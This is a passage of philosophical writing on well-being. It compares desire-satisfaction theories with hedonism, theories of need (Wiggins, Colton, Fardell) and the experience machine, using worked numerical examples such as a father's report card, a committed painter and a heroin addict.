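A variant that isn't in Heathwood's paper separates some of these explanations. A clerk types another boy's grades onto the son's card, and nobody ever notices the mistake. The father sees straight A's and is as happy as in the original case, but his son has failed two subjects.

Suppose the father ultimately wants his son to do well, with intensity 10. The table shows what happens if we add one more item with intensity 6, depending on why we think seeing the A's was good for the father.

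| What counts besides the son's doing well | Correct card | Wrong card |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | −10 |
| He is attracted to seeing A's | 10 + 6 = 16 | −10 + 6 = −4 |
| He wants A's for their own sake | 10 + 6 = 16 | −10 + 6 = −4 |
| He wants to know how his son is doing | 10 + 6 = 16 | −10 − 6 = −16 |
| He wants the pleasure he feels | 10 + 6 = 16 | −10 + 6 = −4 |

If the father mainly wanted to know how his son was doing, the clerk's mistake is worse for him than if he had no such desire, because he wrongly thinks he knows. On the other explanations, he still gets the full benefit of the A's, though his son's failure outweighs it.

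Yu discusses a similar case from Lukas. A businessman wants the people around him to love and respect him, and falsely believes that they do. His life doesn't seem to be going so well, however content he is. Yu then adds two businessmen who have the same desire but no opinion about whether people love and respect them. Only one of them is loved and respected, and he seems better off. Similarly, if two fathers lose the envelope before opening it, the one whose son is thriving seems better off than the one whose son is failing. So pleasure can't be all that matters to how the father is doing.

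To find out whether seeing the A's adds anything, we still need to keep both the son's failure and the father's pleasure fixed. Suppose that in one case the clerk types A's by mistake. In the other, the clerk types the correct grades, but the father has mislaid his glasses and takes them for A's. He is equally happy and equally wrong in both cases, which differ only in whether there are A's on the paper for him to see. If his attraction to seeing A's counts, then leaving his pleasure out of both totals, he scores −10 + 6 = −4 when the mistake is the clerk's and −10 − 6 = −16 when it is his own. It is very hard to believe that he is 12 points better off because the clerk made the mistake. If he wants the A's only for what they show about his son, who made the mistake seems to make no difference to how well off he is.

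Heathwood could reply that such a father was never attracted to the A's, only to his son's doing well. This gives the right result, but then the attraction to A's can't explain why the father benefited in the original case, and the rule would have given the same result. The comparison is less awkward if the father wants the A's for their own sake, because then he presumably does care whether they are really there.

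### Money wanted for its own sake

A father who cares about grades in themselves probably didn't at first. In *Utilitarianism* (1863), Mill describes how people first want something as a means and later come to want it for its own sake. He is trying to prove that people desire only happiness, so he has to account for the obvious fact that some of them desire other things, such as virtue, as ends.

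Mill uses money as one illustration. He says it is originally no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles", because it is worth only what it will buy. But people come to associate money with all the things they get with it, and many end up wanting it for itself. His evidence is that their desire to possess money is often stronger than their desire to use it, and keeps growing while their desires for the things it would buy fall off. Mill doesn't use the word "miser" here, but he is describing one. He thinks power and fame attract people in much the same way, except that they also give some immediate pleasure.

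Mill says that money has then become "part of the end". This can be misleading, since a person can also want a part merely because it belongs to a whole, as with the first half of the song cycle. The miser wants money for itself, not because he has reasoned that it is part of happiness. It has become part of his happiness because he wants it in this way. His desire is therefore ultimate, and it is satisfied when his hoard grows, even if he never spends any of it. A desire theorist who accepts the rule can say that having money used to be merely useful to him and is now good for him in itself. She doesn't have to admire his life, since if he goes hungry to save the price of a meal, that frustrates another of his ultimate desires.

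In the "Hedonism" chapter of *Principia Ethica*, G. E. Moore accuses Mill of contradicting himself, because if people desire money for its own sake, then pleasure isn't the only thing they desire. Mill's answer is that merely possessing money makes the miser happy, or he thinks it would, and that desiring a thing is the same as finding the idea of it pleasant. This doesn't seem to answer the objection, since a miser may enjoy counting his gold because he wants gold, without wanting it for the sake of the enjoyment. But one can accept Mill's account of how the desire develops and still agree with Moore that pleasure isn't its object.

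The process looks much like the spread of attraction that Heathwood describes, in which something becomes appealing because it regularly goes with what we already want. By the end, the miser is attracted to money and wants it for its own sake, so the rule and Heathwood's theory agree. They can disagree only about the period when a thing has become appealing but the person still wants it as a means.

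### Does the desire survive?

We could apply the rough test for mediate desires to the father by taking away his belief that the A's serve his further aims. Suppose he learns that the school hands out grades by lottery and that no university or employer looks at them. If he no longer cares what is on the card, he wanted the A's only as a means. If a B still disappoints him a little, he wants the A's partly for their own sake. In principle the test could also measure how much. If his desire falls from 6 to 2, the ultimate part had strength 2, and under the rule only that part counts.

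It matters which belief we take away. Suppose the miser keeps his savings in banknotes and the currency collapses. He will be distraught and will probably stop wanting the notes, but this doesn't show that he wanted them in order to buy things. More likely he wants to be rich for its own sake, and the notes no longer make him rich. A better test would be to convince him that he will never spend the money. If several beliefs connect the thing someone wants to other desires, we have to remove all of them. A father who learns that grades are random may still want his son to get A's because they please the boy's grandmother.

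A desire may also seem to survive when it hasn't. Mill points out that people often go on doing from habit what they no longer desire for itself. If a retired shopkeeper still picks up every penny he sees in the street, he may love money, or he may just be following a habit of fifty years. Knowing whether finding a penny pleases him would help us tell which.

The opposite mistake is possible too. When the father hears about the lottery, he may be so disgusted with the school that he can no longer enjoy an A, even though he wanted A's for their own sake until then. In theory we should change only one of his beliefs, but news tends to change other attitudes as well.

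Richard Brandt proposed a test that looks similar. Murphy quotes his condition that something belongs to a person's welfare only if "that person would want it if he were fully rational". But a purely mediate desire, such as the desire for a wrench that fits, can pass this test. Brandt's condition removes only mistakes, and we may have to remove a true belief to find out whether a desire is ultimate.

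In practice we can seldom take such beliefs away from people, and asking them what they would want isn't very reliable. Parfit's point that the two kinds of desire are hard to tell apart is therefore also a problem for Heathwood's example. To use the father as a counterexample to the rule, we have to be confident both that he benefits from seeing the A's and that he wants them only as a means. The more clearly we imagine a man who wouldn't care about an A if he learned nothing about his son from it, the less he seems to get from seeing one, apart from good news and a pleasant evening. The distinction may still be important, and the difficulty may only be that we often can't tell how much a person has gained.

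### Reaching a goal by one's own effort

So far it has not mattered whether the person did anything to get what he wanted. Keller (2004), in *Welfare and the Achievement of Goals*, argues that achieving a goal makes a person better off in one respect, even when the goal is crazy, self-destructive, irrational or immoral. He calls this the Unrestricted View. He defines a goal as something a person intends to put some effort into bringing about, and she achieves it only if it comes about partly because of her efforts. He also thinks that an achievement is worth more when more productive effort goes into it.

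In *Welfare, Achievement, and Self-Sacrifice*, Portmore (2007) illustrates the idea with a man who starts a company to get rich. The company goes bankrupt, but a rich uncle dies and leaves him millions, so he has the riches he wanted without having achieved them.

Keller's view doesn't help with the father in Heathwood's example, because the achievement was the son's, unless the father worked for it too by teaching his son algebra. But it might explain other cases in which getting the means seems to be enough. Suppose a woman spends three years learning Icelandic to read her great-grandmother's letters, and the letters burn before she has opened any of them. She wanted the language only for the letters, but she still seems to have gained something from the three years. If she had learned Icelandic overnight by taking a pill, it would be harder to say what she had gained.

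If this is right, her mediate desire still isn't decisive, strictly speaking. The pill would have satisfied it just as well, so if only the hard way benefits her, the benefit comes from the achievement, not from satisfying the desire. For many purposes this makes little difference. Reaching a subgoal by her own effort would be good for her in itself, whatever came of it later. Since the Unrestricted View covers every goal, it has no obvious reason to exclude subgoals. But then catching the ferry is good for Olav even if the singer falls ill, and if she does sing, his effort to catch it counts again towards the concert.

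Portmore gives a reason to doubt that subgoals explain how much someone has to gain from success. Abe and Bert want the same thing equally badly. Abe believes that his only chance of getting it is to press a button on his TV remote once, and Bert believes that his is to press one for an hour a day for a year. Bert seems to have more to gain from success. One explanation is that he has many more subgoals to achieve on the way. But Carl, who has the same subgoals as Bert and a stiffer button that gives him twice as many minor aches, seems to have more to gain than Bert. The number of subgoals can't explain that difference.

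Portmore concludes that what matters is how much a person has invested in the goal, and he measures this by what she has sacrificed for it. On his view, success is worth more when it redeems earlier sacrifices. Contrary to the simple formula, hearing the singer would then be worth more to Olav than to Ines, because he gave up a whole day for it. But Olav gave up the day for the concert, so if the singer falls ill, having caught the ferry hardly seems to redeem that sacrifice.

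A desire theorist may not need a separate principle about achievement. *Flourishing* (2004), a post on a philosophy blog, suggests that people have a further desire to achieve what they want by their own efforts and not merely to get it. If this desire had the right strength, the desire theory would give the same results as Keller's. The post concedes that this may look ad hoc, but it seems true that people want their actions to be effective.

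It also seems to fit the woman who learned Icelandic, if she wanted to be someone who could master a difficult language. Suppose she also had to fill in forty forms to get into the archive where the letters were kept. She completed every form by her own effort, so the Unrestricted View seems to imply that each one left her slightly better off, even though the letters burned. But she had no wish to be good at forms and would have been delighted if somebody else had filled them in, so it is hard to believe that completing them made her better off.

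## Needs: what a painter needs, and whether anyone needs to paint

The woman who learned Icelandic needed to fill in forty forms, but only because she wanted to get into the archive. Other needs, such as the need for food, don't seem to depend on what anyone wants. If some needs matter to how well a life goes and don't depend on desire, a desire theory leaves something out. Fardell (2022), in *Well-Being as Need Satisfaction*, gives the example of a woman who needs money for canvas, paint and brushes to be a painter, and asks whether she needs to be a painter.

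### Needing something for a purpose

An *instrumental* need is a need for something necessary for an end one has. The painter needs canvas because she wants to paint and can't do so without it. A plumber couldn't paint without canvas either, but he doesn't need any if he has no wish to paint. Similarly, McLeod (2015), in *Two Philosophies of Needs*, says that he needs a comfortable room while he is trying to write. When he is doing something else, a comfortable room is still necessary for his writing, but he doesn't need one for that purpose.

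Instrumental needs differ from mediate desires because they depend on what is in fact necessary, not on what the person believes will help. Mara wanted to go to Alaska but never needed to, and the painter may need turpentine without having heard of it. People also want things that are useful but not necessary. If the painter has plenty of wooden board and could paint on that just as well, she might want canvas, but she doesn't need it.

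Instrumental needs can form a chain. If a painter needs canvas to paint and money to get canvas, then she needs money to paint. If she paints only to sell her pictures, and sells them only to keep her house, the chain continues until it reaches something she wants for its own sake. Suppose instead that she wants to paint for its own sake, and then stops caring about it. She no longer needs canvas or the money to buy it, even though the price of canvas hasn't changed. This fits well with the rule that only ultimate desires count.

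The political theorist Brian Barry thought all needs were like this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy*, he held that a need is always "derivative", so the only interesting questions are about the ends. The entry gives an example that seems to count against him. We can sensibly ask what Mary needs a hat for, and learn that she burns easily, but it would be bizarre to ask what a baby needs a clean diaper for. We could name a purpose, but anyone who knows what babies and diapers are would learn nothing from it.

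### A need of her own making

People often assume that needs have a stronger claim on others than desires do. In "Necessity and Desire" (1984), Harry Frankfurt argues that this is false of many needs. Suppose that the painter needs £30 for canvas, her neighbour wants to go to a £30 concert, and a friend can afford to help only one of them. Needing the money doesn't give the painter a better claim, because her neighbour also needs £30 to hear the concert. Otherwise, anyone could strengthen their claim to help just by stating the price of what they want.

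Frankfurt concludes that a need that depends on an optional desire has no more claim on others than the desire has. The painter needs canvas only because she wants to paint. If she could just as well not want to, the need is her "own concoction", as Frankfurt puts it in a passage Fardell quotes.

He makes an exception for desires that a person can't help having. If the painter could switch to pottery next month without regret, her need for canvas has no special claim. But if she can't stop wanting to paint however hard she tries, she didn't invent the need and can't end it by changing her mind. An addict's craving seems to be an even clearer case.

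Being stuck with a desire doesn't seem enough by itself, though. A man may be unable to stop wanting his rival to fail, but this gives his friends no extra reason to help it happen. It also seems to matter how badly someone will suffer if he goes without. Some philosophers therefore define the most important needs in terms of harm.

### Needing something to avoid harm

In "Claims of Need", David Wiggins imagines a man who says he needs £200 to buy a suit. We might reply that he doesn't need £200, because he doesn't need the suit. If he answered that he means to wear it to a party, he would be deliberately missing the point. He has to show that he can't get on without the suit, or that lacking it will blight his life. Wiggins concludes that "need" has a second sense, in which the purpose is part of the meaning. In this sense, a person has an *absolute* need for whatever she must have to avoid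 harm.

We can imagine someone avoiding harm without almost any given thing, so Wiggins limits the futures that count when we say a person "must" have something. He considers only futures that share the actual world's history and laws of nature up to the time of the need, that are realistically conceivable given the economy and technology of that time, and that don't involve morally or otherwise unacceptable acts. Because of the last restriction, someone with no shoes needs money to buy some, even though he could steal them.

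Colton (2023), in *To Have a Need*, sets out the resulting definition. Let $F_t$ be the set of futures that Wiggins allows at time *t*. A person needs at *t* to have *x* at $t_1$ if, for some time $t_2$,

$$\text{in every } w \in F_t \text{ in which she is unharmed at } t_2,\ \text{she has } x \text{ at } t_1,$$

and there is at least one such future. Strictly applied, this means that a man in a collapsed cave whom only a miracle could save doesn't need a miracle. Wiggins has a reason for being strict, because he is mainly interested in needs that could support political claims. One can relax the restrictions to get closer to ordinary speech.

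Colton has other objections that are harder to answer. In one, a man is in the desert at sunset in shorts and a T-shirt. He needs warm clothes, he needs a campfire, and if asked, he would say he needs a dune buggy to drive to safety. But in some of the futures in which he survives, he has a fire and no buggy, and in others he has a buggy and no fire. Since he doesn't have any one of these things in every future in which he survives, on Wiggins's definition he needs only something vague, such as "something that will keep me warm or take me to safety".

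The definition also covers things that nobody needs. If you have a painful dental appointment tomorrow, you will be unharmed tomorrow only if you skip it, so the definition implies that you need to skip it. It has this result because it refers to *some* time at which you are unharmed and leaves out the benefits at other times. It also implies that you need every animal born a thousand years from now to be identical to itself. They will be in every possible future, including all those in which you are unharmed, but that does nothing for you.

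The restriction to realistic futures causes another problem. Suppose you need to turn a key by noon to stop a bomb from exploding tomorrow, but the key is too far away to reach in time. To count this as a need, we have to allow futures in which you reach the key. But a future in which the bomb malfunctions is no less realistic, and in that one you are safe without the key. Or suppose a bomb has a 70% chance of going off soon. You need to keep away from it, even though in some realistic futures you stand next to it and nothing happens.

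Colton proposes instead to compare how life would go with the thing and without it. You need something if having it would make your life from now on less unsatisfactory for a time and better on the whole. A life is "unsatisfactory" when it falls below some threshold, which Colton is inclined to put at what we ordinarily call a good life. For risky cases, Colton uses expected values. The man in the desert needs a campfire because, with nothing else at hand, he would freeze without one. You don't need to skip the dentist, because skipping would leave you worse off in the long run. A luxury on an already good day isn't a need, because that day wasn't unsatisfactory.

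The comparison has a consequence that may seem odd. Suppose the painter has neither canvas nor brushes and can't get any brushes. By the simple definition she still needs canvas, because it is necessary for painting. By Colton's definition she needs canvas and brushes together but doesn't need canvas, because canvas alone would do her no good. Colton defends this kind of result with the example of a passenger on a plane that is going down with no parachutes on board. She needs to put on a parachute and jump, but it shouldn't follow that she needs to jump.

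### Is avoiding harm just another end?

Someone might object that an absolute need is only an instrumental need for a very common end, avoiding harm. Wiggins gives some basis for this objection, because he equates needing something absolutely with needing it instrumentally to avoid harm. If the objection is right, all needs still depend on what somebody wants.

McLeod (2014), in *Absolute Biological Needs*, replies that avoiding harm is an outcome, and that an outcome is an end only if an agent aims at it or at least considers doing so. A hunger striker has stopped aiming at his own health, but he still needs food, and his protest makes sense only because he and everyone else know this. It is hard to believe Per-Erik Liss's view, reported by McLeod, that a man who doesn't want food because he means to starve himself to death doesn't need any.

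Garrett Thomson had already proposed a pattern that covers both kinds of need: in certain circumstances, one thing is necessary for a being to do or undergo another. With an instrumental need, the thing is necessary for one of the being's aims. With a "fundamental" need, Thomson's term for an absolute one, it is necessary for the being to avoid serious harm. So both kinds of need are *for* something, but only instrumental needs are for something that the being aims at.

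Fletcher, in *Needing and Necessity*, agrees that the two kinds have a common structure, but thinks that this makes needs less special. He compares "need" with "must", which we use for what some standard requires, whether the standard is health, the law or geometry. Triangles need three sides, and a candidate needs a certain number of delegates to win a nomination. On this view "need" has one meaning, and Wiggins was wrong to give it two. Fletcher adds that if some needs matter because people are harmed when those needs aren't met, then need isn't a fundamental moral idea. This seems right, but McLeod can accept it. He claims that some needs would exist even if nobody had any aims, and this doesn't require "need" to have two meanings.

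### The plant and the addict

A plant needs light. It has no aims, so it can't have instrumental needs of its own. Its need for light doesn't depend on a gardener wanting it to thrive either, since a weed behind a shed also needs light and nobody wants it to thrive. Elizabeth Anscombe made this point in 1958. Whether you want an organism to flourish may determine whether you act on its needs, but not what they are.

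An instrumentalist could say that plants have purposes in a looser sense, since leaves have the function of catching light. McLeod thinks this reply gives up the argument, because a need that depends only on functions of this kind doesn't depend on anyone's mind. He also thinks it gets the explanation backwards, since we explain what leaves are for by saying that the plant needs light.

Wiggins's definition gives the right result for the plant if we can speak of harm to it. A desire theorist can accept this and still say that, although the plant will die without light, its life can't go well or badly *for* it in the way a person's can. For people, she can say that harm is the frustration of ultimate desires. Wiggins's absolute needs would then depend on desire, though less directly than the painter's need for canvas does. McLeod can avoid this conclusion by appealing to survival, since a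 biologist can find out what an organism needs to stay alive without deciding what is good for it. But then the desire theorist can ask why meeting such a need makes anyone's life go better.

The addict is a harder case than the plant because he has both desires and a life that can go badly. While he wants relief from withdrawal and only the drug will give it, he has an instrumental need for the drug. But ordinary judgements about him are mixed. *The Necessity of ‘Need’* (Shaw 2023) gives an example in which a doctor describes Tom, a heroin addict in withdrawal. It seems true that Tom *has a need* to shoot up, but false that he *needs* to. Perhaps this is because saying that he has a need describes his condition, while saying that he needs to shoot up sounds like advice.

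On Wiggins's definition, Tom absolutely needs a dose of something tonight if he will come to harm tonight in every realistic future without one. As in the dentist case, this ignores what happens later. Colton's definition lets us take that into account. Suppose a satisfactory day has a value of 5. If Tom quits, he has five terrible days worth 1 each and then a hundred days worth 6 each, for a total of 605. If he keeps taking heroin, all 105 days are worth 4 each, for a total of 420. The drug would make the first five days less unsatisfactory, but his life would be worse on the whole, so he doesn't need it. If an unrelated illness will kill him in five days, however, the totals are 5 without the drug and 20 with it, so he does need it.

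Even if Tom chose to start taking heroin, his need for it now may not depend on his desires. McLeod imagines someone who deliberately swallows poison as part of an experiment. His desire caused his need for the antidote, but now that he has taken the poison, he needs the antidote whatever he wants. Likewise, if Tom will come to serious harm without heroin, his need for it is the same whether he chose to start or somebody else implanted the addiction.

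### Needing to paint

These definitions give little support to the claim that the painter needs to paint. She will survive without painting, and may not even fall below the threshold of a good life. But people sometimes care more about other things than about avoiding harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes James Griffin's example of scholars who can have either exercise equipment or an extension to their library. The equipment would be good for their health, so it looks like a need, while they merely want the extension. They still prefer the extension, and Griffin thinks it would be odd to say that others are obliged to provide the equipment instead.

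Fardell thinks a person can really need something like painting. On this account, a need is more than instrumental if satisfying it is necessary for its own sake, its existence is a matter of fact that doesn't depend on what the person currently thinks, and she can't get rid of it just by deciding to. Philosophers usually assume that only minimal needs, which everyone shares, meet these conditions. Fardell argues that some people also have *personal* needs, which come from their commitments.

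A *commitment*, in this sense, is an engagement that a person can't drop at will, and her personal needs are the things it requires her to do. A woman needs to paint if nothing else can take the place of painting for her, but not if she paints because she enjoys it and would give it up for something she enjoyed more. A woman who needs to paint may have chosen painting freely at first and become committed to it later. Joseph Raz based personal needs on the life a person has set out to lead, but Fardell objects that people can sincerely set out on a career and then change their minds.

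The evidence for a commitment is mostly how it feels. A person may find that she simply must do something, which Bernard Williams called "practical necessity". She can feel this and still be able to do otherwise, whereas she may be unable to put her hand into a meat grinder. A tired painter, for example, may find it all too easy to stay in bed while still thinking she ought to be in the studio. The feeling is also fallible. Fardell holds that a person's commitments don't depend on what she wants at the moment, so a painter who is too depressed to want to paint may still need to.

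The addict can't drop his craving at will either. But if he regards it as a mere urge, with no authority over what he should do, then it isn't a commitment on Fardell's account, and so doesn't give him a personal need for heroin. Frankfurt's exception, by contrast, seems to cover both the addict and the painter if neither can help wanting what they want.

| Kind of need | Addict's need for the drug | Plant's need for light | Does it depend on desire? |
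|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | Yes, while he wants relief | Only relative to somebody else's aims | Yes |
| Absolute, in Wiggins's sense | Yes, if he can't avoid harm tonight without it | Yes, if a plant can suffer harm | Only if harm does |
| Welfare need, in Colton's sense | Only if his life is better on the whole with it | Not covered, since the definition is for people | Only if a good life does |
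| Personal, in Fardell's sense | Not if it is a mere urge | No | Not on present desires |

Fardell leaves open what ultimately makes something a commitment. One possibility is that the person would care about it if she were fully informed and rational, which is close to an idealised desire theory. Fardell prefers a view based on Railton's, on which the deeper explanation is the person's drives, abilities and history. A painter might have a strong drive to express herself and a good eye, and have grown up in a house full of pictures. She would then discover that she needs to paint, much as people discover what they are good at.

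### What can make up for painting?

Fardell's theory is mainly about how the parts of a person's well-being fit together. It differs most from the summative formula when someone has to give up one good to get others.

Suppose the painter wants to paint with intensity 10, and also wants a number of small pleasures, such as dinners out, with intensity 1 each. She wants them all for their own sake. If she paints, she can't afford the dinners. If she takes a well-paid job, she can have them all but has no time to paint. With *n* dinners, the formula gives

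$$W_{\text{paint}} = 10 - n, \qquad W_{\text{job}} = n - 10.$$

With nine dinners, painting wins, scoring 1 to the job's −1. With eleven, the scores are reversed. If her desire to paint were a hundred times stronger, it would just take more dinners to outweigh it. But if painting is a commitment and the dinners are not, Fardell holds that no number of dinners can take priority over it, because having them doesn't fulfil what her commitment requires of her.

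This view still leaves room for pleasure, since people enjoy meeting their commitments and can be committed to whisky or science-fiction B-movies. Fardell also allows that everyone may need some frivolous fun.

The difference is greater when both goods are commitments. Suppose the painter is also committed to playing in a string quartet, which she wants with intensity 10, and a hand injury ends her playing. The formula gives her 10 − 10 = 0, as if the painting had made up for the quartet. Fardell thinks commitments are *non-substitutable*, meaning that satisfying one can't make up for the loss of another. But losing the quartet doesn't take anything away from her painting, which can still be a complete success. Fardell also doesn't think the painter would gain by acquiring more commitments and meeting them all, whereas under the formula a second satisfied desire of intensity 10 would double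 her score.

Fardell draws on Henry Richardson's work on how people make general aims more specific to explain how someone can choose rationally between her commitments without a common scale. A young woman feels that she must be a doctor and also that she must be a scientist. If her real commitments are to helping people and to scientific inquiry, she might satisfy both by becoming an immunologist. Similarly, a painter whose commitment is to making art of some kind could turn to sculpture if she lost her sight. If only painting will do, she can't replace what she has lost.

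This kind of reasoning conflicts with what economists call independence, an assumption that the formula shares with standard utility theory. Roughly, the assumption is that how much one consideration counts relative to another does not depend on what else is at stake. Suppose the painter can accept a commission for either murals abroad or small pictures at home. She might reasonably choose the murals, but if she has also committed to looking after her sick mother, the small pictures may become the better choice because she can paint them while caring for her mother. Someone could save the assumption by treating "painting at home while caring for her mother" as a single good with its own value. Fardell replies that if we can always redescribe the options like this, the assumption becomes trivial.

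The most serious objection to Fardell's theory concerns risk. Suppose the painter crosses town for an ice cream, which she wants with intensity 1, and there is a one-in-a-million chance of an accident that would end her painting. By the formula, getting the ice cream is worth 2 to her, because it turns −1 into 1. The risk subtracts only one millionth of 20, or 0.00002, so she should go. This seems obviously right. But if no number of ice creams could take priority over painting, it is hard to see how one ice cream could be worth any risk to her painting. The risk also adds up. If she makes the trip 20,000 times, there is about a 2% chance that an accident will end her painting.

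Fardell takes this objection very seriously but only sketches the reply that, when such risks are justified, people are typically risking some needs for the sake of others. That works well for the drive to the studio. It could also cover some of the ice cream, if she needs a certain amount of fun. But even if she has already had plenty of fun this week, it still seems reasonable for her to go out for another ice cream. If Fardell said that she needed that one too, few pleasures would be left for painting to take priority over.

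## The experience machine: the experience of success without success

The painter needs canvas because she wants to paint pictures. If she wanted only the experience of painting them, she could in principle do without canvas, brushes or even hands. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experience you liked. Scientists would stimulate your brain so that you seemed to be writing a great novel, making a friend or reading an interesting book, while you floated unaware in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. Nozick asked whether you would plug in.

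Nozick thought that we have good reason to refuse to plug into the experience machine, and that this is a problem for hedonism. If pleasant experience were the only thing that mattered to us, we would have no reason to turn down a machine that offered more of it. He suggested that we also care about really writing a novel or making a friend, whereas the machine would only make it seem that we had. He thought that we also want to be a certain sort of person, and that there is no fact about whether someone floating in a tank is brave or kind. Finally, the machine would confine us to a world that people had made.

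There are many other reasons not to climb into a tank, so our answer to Nozick's question may not tell us much about welfare. In a variant by Fehige and Wessels, Jeremy imposes pleasant fantasies on someone who has always declined them. If the fantasies are pleasanter than the life she would otherwise have had, a hedonist has to say that Jeremy has made her better off, which is hard to believe. We may be reacting partly to Jeremy's behaviour, which is outrageous whether or not it harms her. But suppose a faulty hospital monitor causes the same fantasies by accident. Then nobody has wronged her, yet she still seems to be missing the life she wanted.

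### Why the machine frustrates desires

Desire theorists can explain simply what goes wrong in the machine, by saying that a desire is satisfied only if the desired state of affairs obtains. Suppose Lena has three ultimate desires: to write a good novel (intensity 10), to have a close friend (8) and to enjoy her days (6). She enters the machine, and within a few months she seems to have finished a novel and made a loyal friend, and she is having a great deal of fun. The fun is real, because she can enjoy something that doesn't exist. But there is no novel and no friend, so two of her three desires are frustrated. On the simple formula, she scores 6 − 10 − 8 = −12. If she had stayed outside, written the novel and made the friend, but been too anxious to enjoy her days, she would have scored 10 + 8 − 6 = 12.

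Lena never notices that anything is missing, but this doesn't change her score. She still wants to have written a novel and is delighted because she thinks she has, so we can't say that she has lost interest. The machine doesn't threaten the desire theory as straightforwardly as it threatens hedonism, which Heathwood counts as an advantage of the desire theory.

The same explanation works for Jeremy's victim. She wanted not to live in a fantasy, and presumably had plans for her real life. The pleasure may count for something if she wants it while she is having it, but it can easily count for less than what she has lost.

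Some of a person's desires about the world can still be satisfied while she is in the machine. A fan's team can win the cup while he is inside, and on the simple theory this is still good for him. The desires most likely to be frustrated are those to do things oneself and to have real dealings with other people. Even these may be satisfied if several people share a simulation and can talk to each other. Lena might make a real friend there, and a chess player might win a real game.

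We can work out when the machine would be good for someone on this theory. Let *W* be the total intensity of the desires that the machine would frustrate, and *E* the total intensity of her desires for experiences, all of which it would satisfy. Her life in the machine scores *E* − *W*. Suppose that outside she would satisfy a fraction *a* of the first group, measured by intensity, and a fraction *b* of the second. Her life outside would then score (2*a* − 1)*W* + (2*b* − 1)*E*, so the machine is better for her when

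$$(1-b)E > aW.$$

For the machine to be better for Lena, the experiences she would otherwise miss have to outweigh the real successes she would give up. If she were in prison, with no chance of a novel, a friend or a pleasant day, she would score −24 outside the machine and −12 inside it. The desire theory therefore doesn't imply that the machine is bad for everyone.

### People who want only experiences

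If all of someone's ultimate desires are for experiences, *W* is zero and she loses nothing by entering the machine. The music lover may be close to this, at least about music. He was content with a recording of the Pixies, and if the tank gave him the same sounds, it is hard to say what he would be missing.

Lena would also lose less if she wanted to write a novel only to feel proud of it. The novel would then be a means to a feeling that the machine gives her anyway. A theory that counted mediate desires would still take off 10 points for the missing novel, but if only ultimate desires count, she loses nothing by not having written it. So we can't tell whether the machine is bad for her until we know which of her desires are ultimate. If Mill was right that people ultimately desire only happiness, the desire theorist's explanation doesn't apply to anyone.

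People often say that they want an experience when they want more than that. A tourist who pays for "the experience of seeing a whale" would probably ask for her money back if she learned that the crew had drugged her and shown her a film. She wanted to see a whale, which requires one to be there. We therefore can't infer from her wording that she would be happy in Nozick's machine.

Still, there could be people who want only experiences, and they make it harder to use the machine to argue for the desire theory. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, questions the conventional view that the machine refutes hedonism without threatening desire theories. Lowe and Stenberg (2017), in *The Experience Machine Objection to Desire Satisfactionism*, argue that if the machine is a serious problem for hedonism, it is also one for desire theories.

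We can see the difficulty by imagining Viktor, who cares only about how his life feels. Hedonists and desire theorists agree that he should plug in. But someone who rejects hedonism because she thinks a life of illusion is bad for whoever lives it will think it is bad for Viktor too. A desire theorist can reply that when we picture Viktor in his tank, we are thinking of what *we* would miss. This is plausible if he misses out on writing a novel, which he never wanted to do. It is less convincing if he falsely believes he has a loving wife and wouldn't mind finding out the truth.

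The explanation also assumes that the machine doesn't change people's desires. *The Desire Machine* describes a companion device that alters desires by minor neurosurgery, and frustrated desires may not explain what is wrong with altering them this way.

### The stranger on the train

Lena believes she has got what she wanted when she hasn't. Derek Parfit's case of the stranger on the train is the reverse. Parfit imagines that he wants a stranger to be cured, and that the stranger is cured but he never hears of it. The simple desire theory implies that the cure makes Parfit's life go better, and he finds this implausible.

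In Shelly Kagan's version, a man who loves prime numbers hopes that the number of atoms in the universe is prime, and it is. It seems absurd that this should improve his life.

Parfit suggested counting only desires about one's own life, though he admitted that it may be unclear which desires this excludes. Mark Overvold made the idea more precise by proposing that a desire counts only if its object could not obtain at a time when the person didn't exist. The stranger could be cured without Parfit existing, so the desire for the cure doesn't count. Heathwood objects that this excludes too much, because a fan can want her team to win as much as she wants anything for herself, and the team could win even if she didn't exist.

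James Griffin proposed counting only a person's central aims. In his doctoral dissertation, *Desire-Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Heathwood (2005) replies that the man who loves primes may have cared intensely about the atoms for years.

Heathwood thinks the cure doesn't benefit Parfit because Parfit isn't aware of it. If somebody wrote to tell him, it would be much more plausible that the stranger's recovery was good for him. L. W. Sumner had already described a desire theory on which something is good for a person if she wants it, it is the case, and she is aware that it is. This theory excludes the cases of the stranger and the atoms but still allows the fan to benefit from her team's victory.

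Heathwood also mentions an indirect argument for requiring awareness. Suppose you have wanted for years to go skydiving on your fortieth birthday, but when the day comes you dread it. It seems best not to go, so your earlier desire apparently doesn't count. But if you would spend years regretting that you hadn't gone, perhaps you should go, and then your later desire about the past does count. Awareness might explain the difference, because people are often aware that a desire about the present or the past is satisfied, but they can't yet experience the satisfaction of a desire about the future.

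One objection to requiring awareness is that it implies that what you don't know can't hurt you. If a woman's husband has an affair that she never discovers and that affects nothing else she cares about, the theory implies that the affair did not harm her. The theory could instead require awareness for benefits but not for harms. But then, if the stranger on the train had died, his death would have made Parfit's life worse even if Parfit never heard of it, which is at least as hard to believe as the result Parfit complained about.

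Other desire theorists don't require awareness. Barrett and Yu explain the case in other ways, and Lukas accepts that Parfit's life goes better.

### When belief is enough

In *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, Heathwood (2006) defends a theory that goes further than requiring awareness and drops the condition that the person must really have succeeded. Something good happens to a person, on this theory, whenever she wants something for its own sake and believes at the time that she has it. The value of this equals the intensity of her desire. If she believes she doesn't have it, the value is minus that intensity, and if she has no belief either way, nothing good or bad happens to her.

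The table shows how the theories treat a single ultimate desire with intensity 10, assuming that any theory that requires awareness for benefits also requires it for harms.

| What happens | Simple theory | Awareness required | Belief enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| She succeeds and knows it | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| She succeeds and never hears of it | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| She fails and knows it | −10 | −10 | −10 |
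| She fails and believes that she has succeeded | −10 | 0 | 10 |

The stranger's recovery belongs in the second row, where awareness and belief give the same score, so it gives us no reason to prefer belief to awareness. The two scores differ in the last row, where the experience machine belongs.

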